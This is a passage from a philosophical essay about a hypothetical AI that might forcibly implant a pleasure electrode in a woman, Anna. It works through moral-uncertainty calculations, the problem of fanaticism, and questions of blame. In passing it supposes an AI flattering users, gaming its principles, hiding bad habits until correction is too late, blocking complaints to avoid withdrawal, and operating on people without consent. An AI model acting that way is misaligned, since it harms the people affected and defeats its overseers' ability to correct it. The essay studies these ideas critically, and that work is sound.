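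These cases support the claim that it is possible to understand a purpose without pursuing it, but they don't show that this must happen. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, then trained it on the results, which made it less harmful. The model's grasp of ordinary moral language helped to shape its behaviour, much as Loosemore hoped. But the researchers had to build that connection through training, and a model could learn to satisfy the wording of the principles instead of their purpose.

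None of this shows what a superintelligence would do. Training on approval gave GPT-4o a habit of flattering people, which is different from having a plan to get as many thumbs-ups as possible. The imagined AI has such a plan by definition. A future system might be better at seeing what people want, and its makers might train it by methods nobody has thought of yet. It might also be better at hiding a bad habit until it was too late to correct. OpenAI could withdraw its update because users complained and the company still controlled the model, but it might not have withdrawn the update if the model had been able to stop the complaints.

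### An AI that believes in hedonism

Suppose three machines are each about to give Anna the electrode. The first follows a formula for dopamine, the second believes hedonism is true, and the third is unsure whether it is.

Proof that dopamine isn't pleasure wouldn't change what the formula-following machine does, since it never cared about pleasure. The believer would look for a better measure. It would also consider Nozick's argument about the experience machine, at least if it holds its belief as a thoughtful person does, as something that might be false.

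Loosemore's argument is stronger against this believer than against the formula. The believer is trying to get something right, it knows that it can make mistakes, and most philosophers who have thought about the subject reject its conclusion. It may have good replies, such as Roger Crisp's argument that evolution would have made us value truth and accomplishment whether or not they had any value. But Crisp's argument isn't conclusive, so complete certainty would look like the infallibility that Loosemore complains about. A believer that takes this seriously should become the machine that is unsure.

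A machine that is unsure which moral theory is true can score each option by how valuable each theory says it is, weighted by the machine's credence in that theory (how likely it thinks the theory is to be true). It then adds up the weighted values for each option. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of this method in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The method treats uncertainty about whether hedonism is true rather like uncertainty about whether it will rain.

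Suppose the machine is 60 per cent confident that hedonism is true. If it is, the electrode makes Anna 90 units a day better off. The machine gives the other 40 per cent to a rival theory, on which her work, friendships and freedom matter so much that the electrode leaves her 100 units a day worse off. She has forty years left. For simplicity, this example leaves out her distress and assumes that after ten years of inquiry the machine will know which theory is true. The figures are daily averages over the forty years, compared with leaving her alone.

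| Plan | If hedonism is true | If the rival is true | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant a permanent electrode now | 90 | −100 | 14 |
| Wait ten years, then implant it only if hedonism is true | 67.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Implant a removable electrode now, and take it out after ten years if the rival is true | 90 | −25 | 44 |

The permanent electrode is better than leaving Anna alone for ever, but it is by far the worst of the three plans. If the machine waits, it loses a quarter of the possible benefit but avoids all of the possible harm. The argument against acting now is that the machine can't undo a mistake.

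Waiting ten years can be worthwhile even if inquiry is unlikely to settle in that time a question that has been open since Plato. If inquiry fails, the machine can still implant the electrode then, acting on its old credences. If inquiry has a chance *q* of succeeding, waiting is worth 0.75 × (14 + 40*q*), which is more than 14 as long as *q* is above about 12 per cent.

The removable electrode does best in the table because the rival theory there counts only the days Anna loses. Someone who believes in rights would say that operating on her by force is already a serious wrong, and that taking the electrode out later doesn't cancel it. The machine could answer much of this objection by offering her a trial and asking her again once the electrode is out.

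### When the stakes are enormous

This comfortable result depends on the electrode being worth only 90 units a day. Suppose the machine finds the state worth 10,000, so that hedonism now counts the electrode as a gain of 9,990. Suppose also that its credence in hedonism is only 5 per cent. The permanent electrode is then worth

0.05 × 9,990 − 0.95 × 100 = 404.5

units a day. Waiting ten years for a certain answer is worth 0.75 × 0.05 × 9,990, or about 375. So the machine should operate at once and irreversibly, on the strength of a theory that it thinks is almost certainly false. A removable electrode would be better still, at about 476, but the machine might not have one that could produce such an intense state.

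The numbers are far larger with hedonium, so a credence of one in a million might be enough. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss this as the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory can dominate the decision just because an enormous amount would be at stake if it were true, however unlikely we think it is.

The stakes may also be large under the rival theory. If turning humanity into hedonium destroys everything else of value for all future time, a loss of 100 is far too low. If the rival's loss is also 10,000 a day, the machine with a 5 per cent credence in hedonism should leave Anna alone, since 0.05 × 9,990 − 0.95 × 10,000 is about −9,000. The result now depends on how many units of pleasure would outweigh the loss of one friendship or the violation of one right, and the two theories don't share a scale for comparing them.

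Where the theories share no scale, MacAskill and his co-authors favour adjusting them so that none counts for more merely because it uses bigger numbers. In the simplest case, with only two options, one can set the gap between them to 1 on each theory. A machine with a 5 per cent credence in hedonism then scores the electrode at 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 and leaves Anna alone. But the gap under hedonism is now 1 whether the electrode would give her a slightly better day or an ecstatic one, and a hedonist cares most about that difference.

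Another proposal is an imaginary parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its credence and the members bargain. Hedonists with a twentieth of the seats could not wire up Anna by force, but they might secure some distant planets for hedonium, much like David Pearce's compromise. I think most people would want this sort of answer from a machine, but that doesn't show it is correct. A committed hedonist will object that it lets the members representing false theories block an astronomical amount of happiness.

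### Credit and blame

If the electrode turns out to be good for Anna, the formula-following machine still deserves no praise, since it never aimed at her happiness. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim as a person, even though his moral theory is terrible. The machine, by contrast, may happen to do what a correct theory recommends, but not in response to anything about Anna.

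The sincere hedonist has a better claim, since it acts for Anna's sake as it understands her good. It may deserve credit if hedonism is true. Philosophers disagree about whether its sincerity would excuse it if hedonism is false. Gideon Rosen argues that people who do wrong out of moral ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Elizabeth Harman denies this, arguing that someone who sincerely believes slavery is permissible can still be blameworthy for keeping slaves. On her view, an AI that treats Anna's refusal only as a quantity of distress may be blameworthy, however carefully it reached its theory.

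A machine that is unsure but operates anyway resembles the doctor who risked a patient's life to cure a runny nose. It is reckless even if the outcome is good, because it knows that it may be doing something terrible. Its only defence is the size of the possible gain, so whether to blame it depends partly on whether fanatical reasoning is a mistake. If it waits, explains the electrode and lets Anna decide, only a strict hedonist seems to have grounds to blame it, for the days of happiness lost by waiting.

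All this assumes that a machine can deserve praise or blame. Many philosophers think that requires an ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. The believer and the unsure machine seem to have this ability, but the formula lacks it. Others would add that blame makes no sense unless its target can feel guilt, or at least feel something. On that view, none of the three is to blame unless it is conscious.

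The people who built the AI are easier to judge. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns for itself, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, and that it is then unfair to hold them responsible. That might excuse engineers whose machine developed a strange goal nobody could have foreseen, but it would not excuse those who had read about the drip, chose dopamine as the measure, and gave the machine the power to operate on Anna without asking her.
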